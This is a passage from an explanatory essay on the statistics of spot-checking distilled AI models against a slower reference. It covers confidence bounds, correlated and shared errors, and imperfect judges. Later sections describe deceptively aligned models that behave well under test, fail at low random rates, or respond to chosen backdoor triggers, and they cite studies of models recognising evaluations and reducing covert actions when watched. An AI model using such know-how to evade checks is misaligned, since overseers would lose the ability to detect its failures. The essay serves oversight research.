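The 95% means that if checkers use this method on many models, at least 95% of the limits they calculate will be at or above the model's true failure rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that a particular model with a clean sample has a failure rate below its limit.

Suppose a developer has trained 1,000 models, of which 990 fail 1% of the time and ten fail 0.01% of the time. The developer runs 300 checks on each. Nearly all ten good models will pass every check, but so will about 49 of the bad ones, by luck. The method's error rate is still as expected, since the result is misleading for only about 5% of the models. But about 83% of the models that pass every check are bad.

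To state the probability that a model's failure rate is below some value, the checker needs a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the checks. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. After n clean checks, the probability that the true rate is above some value b is then

(1 − b)^(n + 1).

With a uniform prior on the failure rate, setting the posterior probability that the rate exceeds b to 0.05 gives b ≈ 3/(n + 1) after n checks with no failures, or just under 1% for 300 checks. This bound is almost the same as the previous one, but the checker can now say that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below it.

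The uniform prior is a strange belief about a trained model, because it gives even odds that the model fails on more than half of all questions. Other priors meant to add no information give different limits. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 100%, gives a limit of about 1.9/n, or 0.64% after 300 clean checks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives such conflicts as a reason to use an informative prior, based on whatever the checker knows.

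For example, a checker might choose a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999, which has an average of 1 in 1,000. After 300 clean checks, the limit would be 0.23%. This prior is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and adding 998 clean checks, so the checker should be able to justify giving the earlier evidence that much weight. A good record from the previous version might help justify it, but retraining may have introduced new failures.

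The same paper warns that cautious limits can lead to bad decisions when someone uses them in a later calculation. With a uniform prior and 300 clean checks, the expected failure rate is 1/302, or about 0.33%. If a wrong transit report costs $20, the expected cost is about 7 cents per report. A planner who used the 1% limit instead would get 20 cents, and might reject a model that was worth using.

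Kaur uses a simpler prior with only two possible rates, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. If the checker started with even odds, the probability of the higher rate would fall only to about 44%. Kaur then decides how much evidence is enough by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. If deploying a model with the higher rate is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds of the higher rate have to fall to 1 to 100, which takes 9,204 clean prompts.

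### When checks fail together

All of these formulas assume that the checks are independent. Checks on subquestions from the same decomposition tree usually aren't, because the subquestions share a topic and often some wording. For example, the transit model may get many subquestions wrong in a tree about cable cars and none in other trees. Checking 100 subquestions from one tree therefore provides less information than checking one from each of 100 trees.

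The usual correction divides the number of checks by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of checks per tree and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same tree. If ρ is 0, the failures are independent, and if it is 1, the subquestions in a tree all fail or all succeed. With 100 subquestions from each of 100 trees and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 10,000 checks are then worth about 917 independent ones, and the limit after a clean sample rises from 0.03% to about 0.33%.

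The checker can avoid most of this loss by spreading the same number of subquestions over more trees. Ten subquestions from each of 1,000 trees give about as much information as 5,300 independent checks, and one from each of 10,000 trees gives as much as 10,000. The slow reference answers 10,000 subquestions in every case, so using more trees adds almost no work if the service already logs them.

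The correction is approximate because it comes from a formula for the variance of an average. Kaur advises against putting the reduced number into the Clopper-Pearson equation, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and instead recommends a model in which every cluster has its own failure rate, such as the beta-binomial. For the 100 trees above, the beta-binomial gives a limit of about 0.13%. The correlation alone does not determine the limit, however. If a few trees fail on 10% of their subquestions and the rest never fail, ρ is still about 0.1 but the limit is about 0.3%.

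A clean sample also contains no failures from which to estimate ρ, so the checker has to take the value from an earlier model or assume one. Counting trees instead of subquestions is safer. If none of 100 independently drawn trees contains a failure among its sampled subquestions, then at 95% confidence fewer than 3% of such trees do. The failure rate per subquestion can't be higher than that. This limit is about 100 times weaker than the naive 0.03%, but it holds however failures cluster.

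Repeated answers to one question are another kind of cluster. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card reports only the number of prompts. For one of the four, about half of the responses were harmful. A reader can compute an upper bound on the share of prompts that lead to harmful responses, but not on the share of responses that are harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

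The bound holds even when failures cluster, as long as the checker draws inputs independently. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models many variants of the same arithmetic problems. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Random draws include that fraction about as often as it really occurs, so the calculation is still valid. It would be invalid if the checker picked a few fractions, tested hundreds of variants of each, and counted every variant as an independent draw.

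Dependence matters again when a developer combines results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden condition decides the outcome of every step. In a two-step task, each step succeeds with probability r, and so does the whole task, but multiplying the two probabilities would give r². With r = 1%, the true probability is 100 times the calculated one.

### Bounding a rate and estimating it

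A sample with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show how far below that limit the rate is. After 300 checks with no failures, the true rate could be 0.9%, one in a billion or zero. The limit is enough to decide whether the model meets a fixed target, but not to predict the number of failures or to tell whether a new version is better than the old one.

Estimating the rate takes many more checks, because the checker has to see a reasonable number of failures. The standard error of the estimate is about √(p/n), so a standard error of s requires

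n ≈ p/s².

Kim and colleagues consider a model that fails once in 100,000 checks. Estimating this rate with a standard error of one in a million, a tenth of the rate, takes 10 million checks, which would find about 100 failures on average. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 takes only 300,000 checks if none of them finds a failure, though a model with exactly that rate would rarely pass them all.

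Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained a simulated agent for 300,000 episodes to keep a humanoid body standing. After training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Observing 100 falls through random testing would take about 11 million episodes, roughly 37 times as many as training took. They therefore aimed only to estimate the true rate to within a chosen factor, with high probability.

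Comparing two models also takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that a checker needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Showing that one model's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts if the model fails on none of them.

### What the bound covers

The bound applies only to the model the checker tested. If the developer retrains it, even to fix a single failure, the old sample no longer gives a 95% guarantee for the new version. In iterated amplification, every round produces a new fast model, so a claim about each one needs its own sample. Changing the prompt or the randomness setting can also change the failure rate.

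The bound also applies only to the distribution the checker sampled from. *Bellman Language Models* restarts its count whenever the mix of tasks changes. Kaur shows why with an example in which a model fails on every input in one region and nowhere else. If that region makes up almost none of the test distribution but almost all of real use, the test can find no failures while nearly every user gets one. No sample size fixes this, and inputs that are absent from the test distribution don't affect the result at all.

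The definition of failure matters just as much. A checker who counts only verdicts for the wrong transit design will find fewer failures than one who also counts wrong cost estimates, and the two rates need separate limits. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US auditing standard, distinguishes sampling risk, the chance that a sample differs from the whole, from nonsampling risk, which includes all other sources of error. The 3/n limit covers only sampling risk. If the slow reference misses some of the fast model's failures, the true failure rate can be above the limit however large the sample.

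## Judging disagreements when the slow reference can be wrong

The calculations above assumed that the slow reference is always right. But it also makes mistakes, so the two systems may disagree because the reference is wrong, or agree because both made the same error.

| Fast model | Slow reference | Comparison | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agree | Correct pass |
| Right | Wrong | Disagree | False alarm |
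| Wrong | Right | Disagree | Detected failure |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Disagree | Detected failure, if a reviewer examines both answers |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Agree | Missed failure |

The checker sees only the third column. Working out the fourth from it requires a rule for when two answers count as the same, and a way to find out which system was right when they differ.

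### When two answers count as the same

One system may write "the northern route is better" and the other "choose design A" when both mean the same design. If the answer is a choice between fixed options, the checker can make both systems state it in a format a program can match. If the answer is a number, the checker needs to set a tolerance. For example, two estimates of a tunnel's cost might count as equal if they are within 5% of each other.

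The experiment on student-written programs mentioned earlier, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), needed such a rule. Knight and Leveson knew of an earlier study in which programs appeared to have failed because they did the same calculation in a different order and got slightly different numbers. They therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers to a limited precision. Each program produced 241 results per test, of which only the decision to launch an interceptor missile was the real output, but they chose to count an error in any of the results as a failure.

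Free text is harder, because a person or another model has to judge whether two passages mean the same thing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, when comparing pairs of comments on scientific papers, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it made errors at the same rates on transit reports, it would wrongly flag a disagreement in about 3,900 of 30,000 checks where the two reports agreed, and it would miss about 3% of the real differences.

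Either system may also answer the same question differently on different runs. The checker should compare the reference's answer with the one the user received, because a new run of the fast model might not repeat a mistake. To see how much the slow reference varies, the checker can run it twice on each of a few hundred questions. If the reference gives its usual answer with probability 1 − a and a single alternative with probability a, two runs differ with probability 2a(1 − a). So if two runs differ 2% of the time, the reference gives the alternative about 1% of the time. Voting over several runs reduces this variation but not the errors that the runs share.

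### How often students disagree with their teachers

Even with a good rule for equivalence, the checker should expect many disagreements. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained "student" image classifiers to imitate "teacher" classifiers and measured how often their top answers matched on new images. A small student matched its teacher more than 99% of the time on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the best student matched a group of five teachers only 86% of the time.

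Making the students larger changed their agreement with the teacher very little, and adding training examples raised it only slightly. Many students didn't even match the teacher on the examples they had trained on. One student with the same architecture as its teacher matched it on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the researchers started a student close enough to the teacher's final weights, so a faithful copy was possible, but ordinary training didn't produce one.

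Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is only possible if they were right in some of their disagreements. High agreement doesn't prove that a student copied its teacher faithfully. Students of other teachers often agreed with that teacher almost as much, because accurate models give the same answer to most questions.

These percentages come mostly from small image networks, so they don't predict how often a current language model will match its slow reference, but later work supports the general finding. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that agreement never reached 100%, although students that agreed more with the teacher gained more from distillation when training data were scarce. For language models on reasoning tasks, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak link between a student's accuracy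 and its agreement with the teacher. The agreement rate is therefore a poor substitute for the failure rate. At 86% agreement, 30,000 checks would produce 4,200 disagreements, and that total wouldn't show how many were failures.

### False alarms

When the fast model rarely fails, false alarms can outnumber real failures even with a very good reference. Suppose the slow reference is wrong on 1% of questions, the fast model is wrong on 1 in 10,000, and every error by either one causes a disagreement. Then 30,000 checks will produce about 300 false alarms and 3 real failures. A checker who counts every disagreement as a failure will report a failure rate of about 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

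Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. Let p be the true failure rate and q the share of all checks that the comparison flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct answers that it flags, and the detection rate, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Flagged answers are either detected failures or false alarms, so

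q = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate a model's failure rate from the verdicts of an imperfect AI judge. In our example, q is 1.0099%, f is 1% and s is 100%, and the formula correctly returns 0.01%.

However, the checker has to estimate q from a sample. With 30,000 checks, its standard error is

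√(0.0101 × 0.9899/30,000) ≈ 0.058%,

or about six times the failure rate we are looking for. In about 42% of such samples, the comparison would flag fewer than 300 answers and the formula would give a negative failure rate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the failure rate would take about 100 million checks.

The checker also has to know the false-alarm rate f just as precisely. If f is actually 1.02% and the checker uses 1%, the estimated failure rate will be three times too high.

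The correction can be very uncertain even for much more common conditions. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated share with HIV from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV. In a more extreme case, from *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the test's error rates for a dataset depended on just three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

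*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width is useful for comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100. When failures are rare, the labels used to estimate f matter most, because the variance formula gives the uncertainty in f a weight of (1 − p)², which is almost one, and the uncertainty in s a weight of only p².

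### Examining disagreements one by one

For rare failures, the checker therefore has to look at the disagreements themselves. The example has only about 303, or 1% of the checks. If reviewers reject all the false alarms and confirm three failures, the checker can use the ordinary limit for three failures in 30,000 checks, which is about 1 in 3,900.

The checker can first rerun the slow reference on the disputed questions, preferably with a different decomposition. If the reference's errors are random, most of the false alarms will disappear. But a second answer that matches the fast model's doesn't prove that the fast model was right, so a person should still look at a sample of the cases that the rerun removes.

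Reviewers then need a severity scale, which the checker should set before drawing the sample. For the transit model, the levels might be, from least to most severe, a difference in wording, a wrong cost estimate, a wrong verdict, and the approval of a tunnel that would kill passengers. The scale should include every kind of failure the check is meant to rule out, and the checker should state which levels count as failures.

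In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe what happens without such a scale. They studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drink, whose AI judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge wrote 114 notes about problems with order confirmations or the contents of the cart, and filed 113 under brand voice. None of the notes led to a failed check, because nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate that passed or failed each conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none.

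For their largest batch, Zhang and colleagues had one reviewer raise issues and another try to refute them. Of 147 suspected issues, 85 survived. A checker could use the same procedure for disputed answers and count unresolved cases as failures, so that the upper limit on the failure rate isn't set too low. Hiding which system wrote which answer also helps. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the AI judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this draws people towards that verdict.

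Reviewers have to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming even 1% of the 300 false alarms would add three failures and double the count. A second review of each confirmed failure takes little time, because there are so few. Wrongly dismissing real failures is more dangerous, since it lowers the detection rate and nobody looks at those cases again.

Some questions may be too difficult for any reviewer to answer directly. The reviewer can then ask the fast model the subquestions that the slow reference used and look for where their answers differ. For example, the two may favor different transit designs because they estimate different costs for one tunnel, and that cost is much easier to check. This doesn't work if the reviewer can't judge the smaller question either.

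### Measuring the detection rate

Looking at disagreements can't reveal failures on which both systems agree. If the process detects a share s of real failures, each check finds a failure with probability s × p. After n checks with no confirmed failures, the rule of three therefore limits s × p to 3/n, and

p ≤ 3/(n × s).

With 30,000 clean checks, the limit is 1 in 10,000 if s is 100%, 1 in 5,000 if s is 50%, and 1 in 1,000 if s is 10%. If s is unknown, there is no limit, because a process that never detects anything would produce a clean sample even for a model that always fails. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, but says that nobody knows how to build one.

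One way to measure s is to plant known failures. The checker takes questions with known answers, replaces the fast model's answer with a wrong one, and mixes these cases into the ordinary checks so that reviewers can't recognise them. The share of planted failures that the whole process flags and confirms is an estimate of s.

This estimate has its own sampling error. If the process catches all of 300 planted failures, we can be 97.5% confident that s is at least 1 − 3.69/300, or 98.8%. If 30,000 ordinary checks then find no failures, we can be 97.5% confident that s × p is at most 3.69/30,000. Each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so together they show with at least 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 8,000.

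But planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones. People tend to plant mistakes they can think of, and a swapped verdict is more obvious than a cost estimate based on a subtly wrong assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge was better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than problems that appeared only when comparing several turns. A test that used only invented statistics would have overestimated the judge's detection rate.

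A planted error is also unrelated to the slow reference's own mistakes. Suppose the fast model and the reference both underestimate the cost of tunnelling through clay. If the checker multiplies the fast model's estimate by ten, the reference will flag the change every time but never the original error. Edwards and colleagues state that, in general, error rates measured on validation cases must carry over to the main study.

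They may not carry over even from one model to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for an AI judge marking answers to biology questions. A value of zero would mean the judge did no better than chance. The value was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In iterated amplification, the fast model and the slow reference both change every round, so an old value of s may no longer be right.

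Real failures are better test cases than invented ones. A developer can collect them from earlier versions of the model and from user complaints, though users will mostly report failures they can notice. For some questions, the true answer is available from a source other than the fast model or the slow reference. For example, a tunnel's final cost can reveal an error that both estimates share.

### Errors that both systems share

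The fast model and the slow reference are likely to share errors, since the reference consists largely of calls to an earlier version of the fast model. If the reference always makes the same mistake on some kind of question, the fast model is trained to make it too. The better the fast model imitates the reference, the more likely it is to repeat the mistake and pass the check.

To see how much this matters, let c be the share of the fast model's failures on which the slow reference is also wrong, and let a be the share of those on which both give the same wrong answer. If the process catches every other failure, the detection rate is

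s = 1 − c × a.

If the reference is wrong 1% of the time regardless of what the fast model does, c is 1% and s is at least 99%. If c is 90% and a is 87%, s falls to about 22%, and 30,000 clean checks support a limit of only about 1 in 2,200.

In the 1980s, some software engineers proposed testing safety-critical programs in a similar way. They would have separate teams write two versions of a program, and would assume an output was correct whenever both versions agreed. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently by running 27 programs, written by students at two universities, on one million random inputs. All but four of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the joint failures described earlier were about ten times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates.

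One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of those inputs. Comparing the two programs' outputs could have missed all 323 failures if the wrong outputs matched. Some shared mistakes came from the same misunderstanding of the problem. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer forgot that the angle they formed could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

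The programs were short, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of the multi-version method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to reduce shared failures. Similarly, a new prompt for the slow reference may be too small a change to remove an error that comes from the model itself.

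Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked as correct the wrong answers it would have given too. In a spot check, the fast model being marked is likewise usually the weaker of the two. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

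Using more models doesn't necessarily help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong, including seven on which at least 36 chose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

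These studies used multiple-choice tests, which have few possible wrong answers. Two long transit reports are less likely to contain the same error by chance. But most of the models in these studies were not trained to imitate each other, so a fast model trained to imitate its slow reference could share even more errors with it.

A student may also pick up traits that have no visible connection to the answers it trains on. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format and trained a student on the rest. After training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines the effect, and *Cross-Trait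 Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can pass to the student as well.

If this happened in iterated amplification, the developer couldn't find the trait by reading the training examples. Comparing the model with the slow reference might not reveal it either, because the reference could have the same trait. But neither study tested such a loop, and the effect seems fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained students with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model's weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

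The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. One student had learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves. After training, it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when given the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% when the system prompt was empty. The figure before training was 9%. A checker who tested that student without the original prompt could easily have missed the trait.

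## Why random checks miss rare and triggered failures

A checker can draw a proper random sample, use a perfect slow reference, and still miss failures that matter. Suppose the transit model fails on 1 in 100,000 questions. A check of 3,000 questions will find no failures about 97% of the time, because (1 − 0.00001)^3,000 is about 0.97. If the model then answers a billion questions, it will fail on about 10,000 of them.

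The clean result correctly rules out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, as the true rate is a hundred times lower. But a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a million failures in a billion uses, so a clean sample of this size is still consistent with a very large number of failures.

| Failure rate | Chance that 3,000 checks find a failure | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
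| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0003% | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

### The same limit in safety-critical software

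Engineers of aircraft and nuclear software faced this problem decades ago. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait an average of about 114 years to see the first failure.

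Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could reach the target faster by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up in testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

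They found one exception, a system that receives few inputs and runs much faster in testing than in use. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Spot-checking is slower than normal use, because each test requires a reference answer that takes R times as long as the fast answer it checks.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in terms of what a tester should believe. A tester who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failures. In terms of questions, the chance that the next N answers contain no failure after n clean checks is about

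n/(n + N).

For 3,000 checks and a billion uses, this is 3 in a million. To be more confident, a checker needs other evidence, such as a good record for the method that produced the model. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this evidence is usually weak too. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So if nine rounds of iterated amplification have each produced a fast model that met the target, the tenth still has a 1 in 11 chance of missing it, even assuming that it is like the others.

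A low failure rate can also come from many separate flaws. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Suppose the transit model has 1,000 unrelated flaws, each of which affects 1 in 100 million questions. The total failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. A check of 30,000 questions has a 26% chance of finding at least one flaw, but a developer who finds one learns almost nothing about the other 999.

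Cheaper computing has partly eased this problem. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that testers could now simulate far more operation than in 1993, but that doubts about the testing equipment and the "oracle" then mattered more. The oracle decides whether each answer is right, and in a spot check it is the slow reference. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, saying that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

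### Rare, delayed and chosen triggers

Many failures occur only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger, so they aren't scattered at random among the questions as we have assumed so far. The rate of such a failure is the share of questions that contain the trigger, multiplied by the chance that the model fails on those questions. How much we can learn about the failure from a spot check depends on why the trigger is uncommon.

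Some triggers occur in ordinary use, but very rarely. For example, the model might approve an unsafe tunnel whenever the route crosses an abandoned salt mine. If one question in a million involves such a route, a random check of 30,000 questions has a 3% chance of including one.

Combinations of common features can be much rarer than the features themselves. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events". Suppose the model fails only if a question involves a salt mine, a night-time construction schedule and costs in Swiss francs, and each feature appears independently in 1 in 1,000 questions. A sample of 30,000 will contain about 30 questions with each feature, so a checker would find every feature well represented, and the model will probably answer all of those questions correctly. But the chance that any question in the sample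 has all three features is only 0.003%.

Still, a random check measures how often these failures occur in use, and a larger sample gives a tighter limit on that rate.

A delayed trigger can't occur until a later date or event. Suppose engineers adopt a new standard for tunnel ventilation in 2028, and the model misreads every question that cites it. Nobody cites the standard in 2026, so no random sample of that year's questions, however large, can include it. If 5% of questions cite it after 2028, the failure rate will jump to at least 5%. A clean sample of 30,000 questions from 2026 would have put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, which was correct for that year but doesn't apply once questions cite the new standard.

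Testers can imitate some delayed triggers, for instance by changing the date in a question, but not others. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually. Testers can't write the triggering input unless they can solve the puzzle.

Suppose the model fails only when a question contains a particular string of 12 random letters. There are 26^12, or about 95 quadrillion, such strings. Even if each of 30,000 sampled questions contained a random string of this length, the chance that one of them matched would be about 3 in 10 trillion. But someone who knows the string can put it in any question and make the model fail every time.

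Someone who knows the trigger string may need to use it only once, which would barely change the failure rate over a billion answers. Attackers can also find inputs that already cause failures, without anyone having planted a trigger. The Alignment Research Center points out that attackers may search with more resources than the developer did.

| Trigger | Example | Chance that 30,000 random checks include it | In use |
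|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | One question in a million | 3% | About 1,000 times in a billion questions |
| Delayed | A standard adopted in 2028 | None before 2028 | 5% of questions after 2028 |
| Chosen | A string of 12 random letters | About 3 in 10 trillion | Whenever the attacker sends it |

For delayed and chosen triggers, the measured failure rate is irrelevant, because the harm comes from questions outside the distribution the checker sampled.

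### Malign and benign failures

The kind of failure also matters. Christiano calls a failure benign if the model meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle and performs badly. For example, the transit model might produce a nonsensical verdict about a cable car on a glacier. He calls a failure malign if the model stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. A model that had learned to favour designs that give it control of the signalling system might argue for them persuasively.

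Benign failures can still be dangerous. Christiano compares them to security holes, which an attacker can exploit and which may be disastrous if the stakes are already high. But benign failures don't systematically push the world in a direction people would reject, and he thinks eliminating all of them is neither necessary nor possible. He considers malign failures a threat to humanity in their own right, but less likely than benign ones, and he thinks developers might be able to rule them out even in the worst case.

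The line between the two isn't always clear. Christiano's example is a system that predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will exploit the error. The original mistake was only incompetence, but it produces a capable system working against the person.

A benign failure depends on the question, so the model is as likely to fail on a given question during a random check as in use, but a model with a malign goal may be able to detect when a failure would be noticed and avoid failing then.

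### Failures that depend on recognising a test

The Alignment Research Center uses the term "deceptively aligned" for a malign system that pretends to be benign. Such a system might behave well whenever it suspects it is in training and cause harm only when it believes the harm will be real, so the absence of any sign of a test would trigger the failure.

A model's ability to recognize tests can ruin a spot check even when it isn't very reliable. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the questions it believes are real and on none it believes are tests, and mistakes a test question for a real one once in 1,000 times. Its failure rate on test questions is 1 in 100,000, so a sample of 30,000 has a 74% chance of being clean. If it is, the checker will report an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for a model that fails on 1 in 100 real questions.

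A deceptive system might not even need to recognize when it is being checked. The Alignment Research Center notes that a model usually spends much more time in deployment than in training, so it could act harmfully at random with a small constant probability. If that probability were one in a million per use, the system would have a 97% chance of passing 30,000 checks, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. These arguments are about what a capable system could do and are not evidence that any current system has such a plan.

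There is evidence that models can recognise tests. For their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges and 50% for guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

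Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found causal evidence that OpenAI's reasoning models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated. The researchers could see this awareness in the models' written reasoning. A fast model that gives only a verdict provides no written reasoning, so a checker couldn't tell from its answers whether it had recognised the test.

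Neither study covered a fast model distilled from a slow reference. A model that answers in a single call may be worse at recognising tests than one that reasons at length, but the checker would have to measure this.

### Checking live records

The checker can remove the signs of a test by choosing the questions after the fast model has answered them. The service stores every question and answer from normal use, and the checker later draws records at random and runs the slow reference on those questions. Because the model answers before the checker makes the selection, nothing in a question can reveal whether its answer will be checked. The checked answers are therefore a fair sample of all the answers, and the 3/n limit holds for the period the records cover.

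This only works if the checker uses the stored answers. If it reran the fast model instead, the model could detect the test, perhaps from an out-of-date timestamp. Before deployment, the new model has no live records, so the best substitute is to run it on real questions from an older log. These are probably harder to identify as tests than invented questions, but the model may still detect that they are old.

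Live records also make delayed triggers visible once they start to occur. How much damage happens first depends on the share of answers that the developer checks. If the developer checks each answer with probability f, and the slow reference catches every failure it sees, then the average number of failures up to and including the first one caught is

1/f.

If the developer checks one answer in a thousand, the model will fail about 1,000 times on average before the developer detects a failure, and there is a 5% chance that it will fail about 3,000 times or more first. These numbers don't depend on how common the trigger is, because a more common trigger speeds up failures and detections equally.

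At $20 per wrong report, 1,000 failures would cost $20,000, which a large service might accept. But if a service answers 1,000 questions per second and starts to fail on 5% of them, a one-day delay in checking will add another 4.3 million failures.

When a single failure would be catastrophic, random checks must catch the first one, and the chance of examining it is f, or 0.1% in this example. Even then, the checker finds the failure only after the model has given its answer. An attacker who uses a trigger once will also escape detection 99.9% of the time.

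Drawing checks from live records doesn't fully prevent the model from recognizing tests either. The model can't predict which answers the developer will check, but it may be able to distinguish a small trial with a few hundred users from a full launch, or the first month of service from the second year. If it behaves well until the full launch or the second year, its failures have a delayed trigger.

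### Backdoors and distillation

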